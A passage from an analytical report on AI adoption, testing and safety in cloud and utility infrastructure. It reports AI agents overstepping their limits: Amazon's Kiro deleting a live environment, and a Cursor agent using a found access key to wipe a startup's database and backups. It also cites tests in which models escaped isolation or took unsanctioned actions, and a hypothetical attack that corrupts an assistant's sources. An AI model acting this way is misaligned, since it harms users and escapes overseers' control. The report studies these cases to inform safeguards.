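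A sudden drop in demand can also cause problems for a grid. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge arrester failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Equipment on the line automatically tried to restore it several times, resulting in six brief faults in 82 seconds. NERC reported in a January 2025 incident review that the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand.

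The data centers had disconnected themselves. They protect their computers by switching to batteries and backup generators when the grid's voltage dips. At many of the Virginia sites, the controls counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. A single dip would not have triggered this, so a study of a single fault would have missed it.

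With so much demand gone, the grid briefly had too much power. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. The rise was small enough to manage, but, as with the solar losses, a similar event might be more serious if the same controls governed several times as much capacity.

From the owners' point of view, the controls had worked, because the computers kept running. But grid planners had not studied what would happen if dozens of sites followed the same rule together, and no general standard required large customers, unlike generators, to stay connected during faults. Virginia is therefore an example of a missing standard more than a neglected one. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of market discipline depends on existing standards, and large data centers grew faster than the grid's rules for them.

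The race to build AI is a plausible source of pressure here. The White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, called for a grid that could keep up with AI. That October, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider rules for connecting large customers faster, including studies that might take only 60 days for some customers that agree to reduce their demand when asked. This pressure for national standing is documented and bears directly on the time available for testing. But it came after the 2024 failure in Virginia, and backup systems that count voltage dips were in use before the current AI boom. There is no evidence that the race caused that failure.

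Regulators have begun to treat large customers more like power plants. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that set connection standards for customers using 75 megawatts or more and provided for cutting their demand in an emergency. In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending that utilities get better models of large customers and study how these customers' equipment responds to faults. A fast study can be adequate if the model is accurate, but experience with solar plants suggests that accurate models take a long time to obtain. ERCOT had required detailed models from solar plants since 2016, and five years later it still had not validated the models for the plants that tripped at Odessa.

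## Amazon's cloud: AI agents allowed to change live systems

Northern Virginia also has one of the 39 regions, or groups of data centers, from which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and software over the internet. Companies that use these cloud services run fewer servers of their own, so a fault at AWS can stop many businesses at once. The Virginia region's failure in October 2025 disrupted the messaging service Slack, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). It also disrupted the payment app Venmo, and people phoning call centers that used Amazon's software heard busy tones or silence. AWS's main cloud services therefore count as critical infrastructure, although some of its smaller tools do not.

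By late 2025 some AWS engineers were letting AI agents use their production access, which is permission to change the systems customers are using. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as running commands on live computers. Engineers usually try a change first on a separate copy of the system, where deleting everything and starting again does no harm.

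### Two accounts of the Kiro interruption

AWS launched an AI coding agent named Kiro in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service ran. Employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

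Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI as the story claims". It said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

| Point | Employees' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A tool customers use to explore their AWS costs | The same tool, AWS Cost Explorer, in one region |
| How long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no duration given |
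| Role of AI | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A coincidence; any tool or manual action could have done the same |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second event | An AI tool was involved in an earlier disruption | No second event "impacted AWS" |

Both sides agree that Kiro was in use, that the engineer had more access than they should have had, and that AWS tightened its checks afterwards. Amazon has not publicly denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

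Amazon's position on the second event is less clear. It first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A day later it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the disruption affected an internal system, so the denial does not mean that nothing happened.

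Outsiders can't settle these points because they have only conflicting accounts from anonymous employees and from AWS, which sells Kiro. AWS wrote an internal review of the December interruption, but it promises a public summary only for failures with broad and significant effects on customers. As of July 2026, the latest summary on its list was for a failure in October 2025.

### The missing approval

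According to the Financial Times, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who used them and gave them the same permissions. Changes to a live system normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers in these two cases did not need it. According to AWS's statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. But asking the person who started the task is a weaker check than asking a colleague, particularly if that person has come to trust the tool.

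After the interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. If AWS already required a second approval for changes like this one, it used Kiro with less checking than its own rules required, and this was a case of under-testing. That conclusion is uncertain, because the word "mandatory" suggests that the earlier rule had exceptions.

The incident can be both "user error", which Amazon blames instead of AI, and a failure to test the agent's authority properly. Someone gave a role too much power, and nobody found out until an agent used it. In a hazard analysis, AWS would have asked how much damage Kiro could do with the engineer's permissions. AWS could then have run the agent under the same role on a copy of the system to see whether the agent could delete the environment. Amazon is probably right that a human or an ordinary script could have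 done the same damage, but that is another reason to check the role before using it.

There is still disagreement about what to fix. Narrowing Kiro's permissions solves the problem if they were the only cause. But if Kiro also tends to choose drastic solutions, it could do damage even with permissions that would be safe for an experienced engineer, who would presumably hesitate before deleting a live service. Nobody has published the records that would show why Kiro chose deletion.

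Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This may be correct. If most developers use AI every week, many outages will involve AI even if it doesn't make them more likely. To find out whether it does, Amazon would have to compare failures per change with and without AI, and it gave no such figures.

### The retail failures of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site is separate from AWS, and few people would call it critical infrastructure. Its problems are relevant because the same company was rapidly adopting the same kind of tools, and because some of the company's internal discussion became public.

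On March 2, 2026, customers saw the wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. An internal review named Amazon Q as one of the primary contributors, according to Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*. Three days later, the site failed for about six hours. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon said the second failure involved a faulty "software code deployment".

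Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on March 10. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common features. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note also listed as a contributing factor the new use of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that somebody deleted the reference to AI's role before the meeting.

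Amazon replied that the outages had separate causes and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who used AI tools.

These accounts may be consistent with each other. The engineer who followed the bad advice could have been using Q on March 2, in which case the internal review and the public reply describe the same event. The far larger failure of March 5 has no documented link to AI. The deletion looks bad, but an editor might have removed the phrase because it was wrong, and nobody has publicly explained the change.

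The sentence about safeguards is the stronger evidence because someone inside the company wrote it before the publicity and acknowledged that engineers were using AI in ways the usual checks did not yet cover. Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most important retail systems. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

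### Pressure to use AI

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking whether they did. Some staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard that ranked them by use. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports one employee's complaint of "so much pressure" to use the tools. Another employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

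Amazon told staff that their ranking would not affect performance reviews. It shut the leaderboard down in May 2026. Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a group of employees had built it informally. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

There is good evidence that Amazon pressed its developers to use AI, but less evidence that it did so because of competition. Meta and Microsoft had similar practices, and Amazon had a commercial reason to show that its own engineers relied on Kiro, because it sells Kiro to other companies. But a company might also set a target for AI use simply because it expects to save money. Nobody has connected Amazon's target to the decision to let Kiro act without a second approval, and a developer could have met the target by asking an AI tool one harmless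 question a week.

Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that their units then handled more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes the connection. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, adding a second reviewer will help less than it seems to.

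### October 2025: a larger failure without an AI agent

Two months before the Kiro interruption, ordinary automation caused a far worse outage at AWS. It began with a timing fault in the software that updates the address of DynamoDB, a database service where many other AWS services store their own records.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which matches names to network addresses. The machines behind the name change constantly, so software updates the entry. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components of this software. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of an Enactor, in separate locations, put the plans into effect. An Enactor checks only once, before it starts on a plan, that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

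On the night of October 19, the components acted in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and started work, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began deleting plans that were much older than its own. At the same time, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan there with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date and did not stop it.
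4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and every machine's address disappeared from the entry.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. An Enactor that rechecked the plan's age at the moment of writing would have avoided this sequence. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would keep working if one failed, but the fault could occur only with at least two running. Copies of the same program can share a mistake, as the Canadian nuclear inspectors warned, and here the copies also interfered with each other.

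Engineers restored the address after about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted more than 14 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB to check in with each one every few minutes. By the time DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed to reconnect that their attempts expired before the system could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Other systems then fell behind. A similar backlog left Waymo's cars stuck that December, when their requests for confirmation piled up during the San Francisco power cut.

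AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also promised new tests of how the server manager recovers, which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered a recovery on this scale. The timing fault is harder to blame on under-testing, because it appeared only when a long delay in one Enactor coincided with a cleanup by another, and a test would have had to reproduce both. AWS describes no deadline or rival that hurried the software's release, so the case does not support an explanation based on competition. It does show that removing AI agents from a cloud would not prevent its most damaging known kind of failure.

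### Limiting what an agent may do

By late 2026, the publicly known incidents most like Amazon's had happened mainly to cloud customers rather than rival cloud providers. This is weak evidence that Amazon's competitors were more careful, because providers have little reason to publicize small internal failures.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a startup. The agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code and used it. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the backups were lost too. In another case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's Claude Code manage an update to a website hosted on AWS. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the tool misidentified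 what it could safely delete and destroyed the live site, including years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for removing the checks that would have prevented the loss.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such harm, and a count of failures doesn't measure how many tasks agents completed safely. Still, the PocketOS case shows why a person watching the screen is a poor safeguard against an agent that can finish the damage in seconds.

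Matt Garman, who runs AWS, explained in December 2026 why even a very reliable agent can be risky over a long task. The arithmetic is the same as for reactor shutdown tests. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of making none is:

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Garman rounded this to about 35 percent. The calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, but an agent can't undo a deletion if the backups are gone.

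Having a person approve every step would catch some errors, but Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. He adds that companies want the benefits of agents before their competitors get them. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that a less safe arrangement will outcompete one in which people approve everything. AWS responded to the Kiro interruption by requiring more human review, but within a year it was offering customers a way to need less human review.

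That product, AWS Greenlight, lets a customer write rules for an agent in plain language and converts them into limits that the agent cannot override. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that it then uses mathematical logic to look for gaps, including combinations of permissions that together allow something the customer did not intend. AWS also previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Kiro inherited all of its user's permissions, which an agent with its own identity does not have to do.

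Enforced limits are a form of independent protection, because they work even when the agent's judgment is bad. But like any specification, they cover only what someone wrote down. If a customer forgets to write a rule about backups, the backups can still be lost, even with mathematical proof that the agent obeys every rule. Greenlight was only in preview in early December 2026, so it has no operating record yet.

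## AI in power and water utilities: what it controls and how it is tested

Power and water utilities use AI mainly to forecast, inspect and advise. In the best-documented cases where AI controls equipment, engineers have limited what it can do, so it has less freedom than Kiro had at Amazon. How much the AI controls matters because a badly tested forecasting tool usually does much less harm than a badly tested tool that opens valves.

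### What utilities use, by level of authority

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts demand, weather or equipment failures | Outage predictions at New York utilities |
| Advice | Recommends an action to a person, who decides | Analysis of outage reports in California |
| Bounded control | Changes settings within fixed limits, while ordinary controllers run the equipment | Tesla's battery software in South Australia |
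| Direct control | Operates the equipment itself, with nobody approving each action | Valves in a Japanese chemical plant |

Forecasting and inspection are well-established uses of AI in the power sector. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities use machine-learning models to predict demand and weather and to manage the trees near power lines. The New York Power Authority looks for these trees in drone pictures. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of power, but operators keep reserves for this and can usually see the error growing during the day.

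National Grid, another New York utility, uses a system called GridCARE to help find capacity on its network for large new customers. The system advises planners and does not control the grid, but a planning mistake could go unnoticed for years, as the faulty computer models of Texas solar plants did.

Other tools advise the people who run the grid hour by hour. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, which uses a language model to analyze reports of equipment outages that staff otherwise search by hand. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department is funding tools to support operators in real time. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists decision-support tools that combine several AI agents among recent uses of AI in infrastructure.

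Advice can seem safe because a person makes the decision, but too many false alarms teach people to ignore it. Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers, and 5 of them will fail next month. Its model flags 90 percent of the failing transformers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones. The chance that a flagged transformer is really about to fail is:

(0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.08

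About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, even though the model's error rates seem acceptable. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

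At the third level, Tesla's Autobidder software controls when grid batteries charge and discharge, including the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Utility Dive also lists demand response, in which a utility turns down customers' equipment when demand is high. CISA says some modern equipment controllers run small trained models that help balance load or maintain a known safe state. CISA's list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common these models are.

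Detailed accounts of AI directly controlling equipment in power or water utilities are hard to find, but there is one from the chemical industry. In early 2022, an AI that the Japanese company Yokogawa had helped develop operated valves in a distillation process for 35 days, a job operators had previously done by hand. Yokogawa and the plant's owner first trained the AI in a simulator and had people review its decisions. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023.

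Good figures for each level are also scarce. A survey that records only whether a utility "uses AI" does not distinguish a chatbot in the billing office from a controller at a pumping station.

### How Google moved from advice to bounded control

Google's data centers have gone through two of these levels. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that a model had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. The model recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators checked them and made the changes themselves. The operators found this took too much effort.

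By August 2018 the AI was changing the settings. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, then chose the one that would save the most energy without breaking the operators' safety rules. It discarded any action whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. The data center's ordinary control system checked each choice against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and if the AI stopped working, control returned to the rule-based system.

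DeepMind reported savings of about 12 percent at first, rising to around 30 percent within months as the AI gathered data. Its engineers had kept the limits narrow, accepting smaller savings. In a later trial with the equipment maker Trane, a related system saved about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at another. All these figures come from the developers.

This is close to how Pinker describes engineers, as people who build in small steps. Google also stopped having people approve each action, which is the kind of change that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. But it did so because the approvals were tedious, and there is no sign that pressure from a rival hurried the decision.

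Mistakes in cooling are fairly easy to correct because a building usually takes minutes to overheat, which gives the ordinary system time to take over. If Google's servers do fail, Google pays for the damage. By contrast, the solar plants at Odessa tripped in a fraction of a second, and most of the risk fell on other users of the grid. Google also owned both the AI and the buildings, so its operators could ask the developers how the model worked, which a utility that buys its AI may not be able to do.

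### Why learned models strain safety standards

The inspectors at Darlington compared the shutdown software with its requirements, section by section. This would not work on a neural network, because its behavior depends on a huge collection of numbers set during training. An inspector could read all of them and still not know what the network would do when a sensor freezes. Makers of language models also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer next time, and passing a test once proves less than it would for ordinary software.

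IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. In 2024 the international standards bodies published a technical report on AI and functional safety, but it contains only guidance. CISA warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems. Researchers are developing tools that explain a model's decisions, but CISA says it is unclear whether they are good enough for operational technology.

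Learned models are also least reliable in conditions that their training data did not include. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI built to handle statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises. Some arithmetic shows why a utility might not notice this weakness. Suppose a severe ice storm hits a region in one year out of 20, on average. The chance that five years of records include no such storm is:

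(1 − 0.05)^5 ≈ 0.77

A model trained on those records would therefore probably have had no such storm to learn from. Its overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem. If one ten-hour storm occurred in 20 years, a model that was wrong throughout it and right at all other times would still be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Engineers can add simulated storms to the training data, but a simulation includes only the effects they knew about.

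Suppliers can also change a model after the utility has tested it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a product can gain features long after the utility approved it, because the supplier can switch them on later, and that an updated model can alter the information on an operator's screen. An employee may also connect an approved tool to new data. The utility's usual process for approving changes may miss all of these, much as CrowdStrike's customers had no chance to test its file. A model can also become less accurate without an update if the plant around it changes, which CISA calls model drift.

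### What independent protection can and cannot do

Independent protection works with learned models too. If a water company lets an AI set the chlorine dose, a simple monitor with its own sensor could stop the dosing pump whenever the chlorine level gets too high. Engineers can test the monitor in the ordinary way, and the supplier can update the AI without affecting the monitor.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in infrastructure, recommends a broader version of this idea called bounded deployment. This approach limits what the AI can connect to and how much damage it could do, and requires human approval at certain points and a way to undo changes.

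Shutting down is not always safe for a utility, as the solar failures at Odessa showed. A water company that stops treating water may soon have to cut off its customers or send them unsafe water.

Limits on each machine also do little to prevent problems caused by many machines acting together. Suppose 200 pumping stations use the same model, and it starts all their pumps the minute electricity becomes cheap. Each pump stays within its limits, but demand on the grid jumps suddenly, and the protection at a single station cannot detect that.

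Bad advice can also cause harm that independent protection does not prevent. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults using manuals and past incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. Protective relays may save the switched equipment, but the action can still put more stress on neighboring parts of the grid. The same harm could occur without an attacker, because a model can also give bad advice by mistake.

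CISA wants utilities to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if an AI fails. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to do this. A utility that keeps its manual controls but stops practicing with them may therefore have a weaker backup than it thinks.

An AI agent might also get around limits that exist only in software. Ampyx Cyber describes OpenAI tests in July 2026 in which models escaped their isolation controls and ran code on the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Both sets of tests measured hacking ability, which made such behavior more likely, and neither involved a utility. The results are still a good reason to put the final layer of protection in separate equipment that the AI cannot reach.

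### Is adoption outrunning the checks?

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They want safeguards now because changing course will become harder and more expensive as utilities come to depend on AI. They also expect AI to replace some workers, leaving fewer people who could step in when it fails.

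The internet comparison is apt because utilities benefited from going online but took on risks they understood only later. But it is an argument about where the industry is heading and does not show that any particular utility has skipped a test. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, similarly says that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor it. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

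Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that on September 17 the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI. The commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and submit their policies for managing it. It will compare these policies with commonly accepted frameworks. Its concerns include false answers, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

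Utilities must then report twice a year and say whether each model is generative AI or an older kind of machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The article describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country. National Grid said it would provide the list and pointed to its existing policies for protecting customer data and meeting regulations.

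Regulators can use a list of tools to identify which ones affect live equipment and then ask how the utility tested them, but the list itself cannot show whether the testing was adequate. The inquiry also suggests that outsiders have had little information about these tools.

### Unapproved AI in Australian infrastructure

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how infrastructure companies use AI. "Shadow AI" means AI that employees use without their organization's approval. Researchers from Australia's national science agency interviewed 32 people, mostly executives or senior managers, at 27 organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten organizations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. The researchers found interviewees through professional networks, spoke with them for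 45 to 60 minutes, and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organizations said unapproved use of AI tools was common. The other organization had blocked such tools early. One interviewee estimated that 80 or 90 percent of staff used them, and another said anyone who denied it was "probably dreaming". Staff mostly used chatbots to write documents, look up regulations and help with code. Some had uploaded engineering drawings or confidential documents. One organization's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts about possible data leaks in a month.

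None of the interviewees knew of employees secretly using AI agents or using unapproved AI for safety-critical work, and none reported a major incident. The study therefore does not show that untested AI is running Australia's pumps or power lines. However, managers might not know about every case. Some said that administrators, who have wide access to computer systems, also used unapproved AI, and one said they "can install anything". The researchers acknowledge that their interviews may underrepresent what happens on the front line.

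The sample was not random, so the result of 26 out of 27 can't be generalized to all Australian infrastructure. The result is still hard to dismiss, because managers had little reason to exaggerate a problem that reflected badly on them.

The same study provides some of the best evidence of caution. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe official adoption of advanced AI as careful and tightly controlled. Every organization they studied had blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice. Some had switched off risky features in approved products, including AI agents, and some gave staff a separate environment for experiments. One interviewee said that only a few well-trained people could access the most sensitive systems.

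Interviewees complained, however, that four- and five-year planning cycles were too slow for a technology that changes so quickly. Employees who wanted to save time used unapproved tools before an approved one was available, and many kept using them afterward. Several managers feared that strict bans would push staff onto personal phones, where nobody could monitor their AI use. A slow approval process can therefore protect the control room while the rest of the organization uses AI that nobody has checked. Suppliers added to the problem by turning on AI features in products that the organization had already approved.

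### Where the pressure comes from

HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* says that AI is disrupting the usual sequence of planning, buying, testing and gradual introduction. It lists competitive pressure among the forces behind AI's adoption, along with operational demands and the promise of greater efficiency.

Competitive pressure to under-test automation is plausible for companies that generate power or trade it from batteries, because they compete on price. It is less plausible for a water company or a local electricity network, which usually has no rival in its area. The Australian managers mostly described pressure to save time and meet deadlines. None of this shows that companies feared losing customers.

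Competition can still affect a monopoly utility indirectly. Its software suppliers compete with each other and may add AI features because their rivals have. Data-center companies want grid connections quickly, which gives utilities a reason to use tools meant to find spare capacity. Concern for national standing adds pressure too. Pendleton and colleagues mention a widespread desire to "lock in American technological dominance", along with reflexive opposition to regulation. These pressures are real, but nobody has linked them to a specific test that a utility skipped.

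### Which rules require testing

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is the most specific about testing. It tells utilities to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, it tells them to try it on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems separate from live operations, and only then on live equipment.

CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It advises utilities to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, and to set a performance threshold below which they return to ordinary automation. Their contracts should require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and let the utility switch it off. The guidance is voluntary, but it could still matter after an accident, because investigators could compare what the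 utility did with a published account of good practice.

NERC's reliability standards bind the owners and operators of North America's main power grids, but they do not cover water utilities or most local distribution networks. One of them, CIP-010, requires utilities to record the software on important control systems and to authorize changes to it. For the most critical systems, utilities must generally test a change before making it. Because CIP-010 is a cybersecurity standard, the required tests check whether a change would weaken the system's defenses, not whether a model gives good advice in conditions such as an ice storm.

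Ampyx Cyber points out that an update to a supplier's model might not count as a change under CIP-010. The record the standard requires covers items such as the operating system, installed programs and security patches. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, its behavior can change while every item in the record stays the same. Ampyx Cyber also asks whether an agent can inherit an employee's access rights, as Kiro did.

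The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The provider must assess the risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. For infrastructure, however, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside inspector.

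It is unclear whether an AI that runs a water utility's pumps every day counts as a safety component under the Act. The Act's introductory text describes a safety component of infrastructure as something that protects people or equipment but that the system does not need in order to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. The AI might not fit that description. The formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, so regulators could reasonably decide that the AI qualifies.

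The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027, for uses such as infrastructure. The Commission's specific reason was late technical standards, which would have left companies unsure how to comply. But it presented the delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Competitiveness was therefore part of the official case for postponing mandatory tests, although the missing standards were a good reason on their own.

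The delay could have lasting effects because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities get a longer deadline instead of a permanent exemption. A private utility that installs an AI safety component in 2027 may therefore never have to meet the Act's testing requirements for it.

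## What models and statistics say about competition and safety

Most of the cases so far became well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often competition leads companies to test less. To study that question, some researchers instead model a race mathematically and work out what a sensible competitor would do. Others count accidents or test results across a whole industry, including the firms where nothing went wrong.

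### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They think the model also applies to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team is given a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and puts its system into use. The system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

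A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* represents how much skill matters. When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With *n* teams, each chooses:

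*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When there are two teams and *µ* and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

To see why neither team becomes more careful, suppose one cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.5 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance is worth 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That lowers its expected value by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which cancels the gain.

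Both teams would be better off if they agreed on complete safety. Each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that chose complete safety on its own would win only one race in eight.

The equations give these chances of disaster under other assumptions:

| Teams | Skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
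|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill both reduce the danger, and in these examples more teams increase it. Surprisingly, knowledge also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

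In the model, a team that causes a disaster suffers as much as everyone else, but it still cuts corners on safety to avoid losing the race. The model therefore does not depend on the usual explanation for races to the bottom, which Narayanan and Kapoor also give, that firms leave other people to bear the harm from accidents.

The percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity or *µ* for a real industry, and the results depend heavily on both.

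### Luck, and what rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, but more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50.

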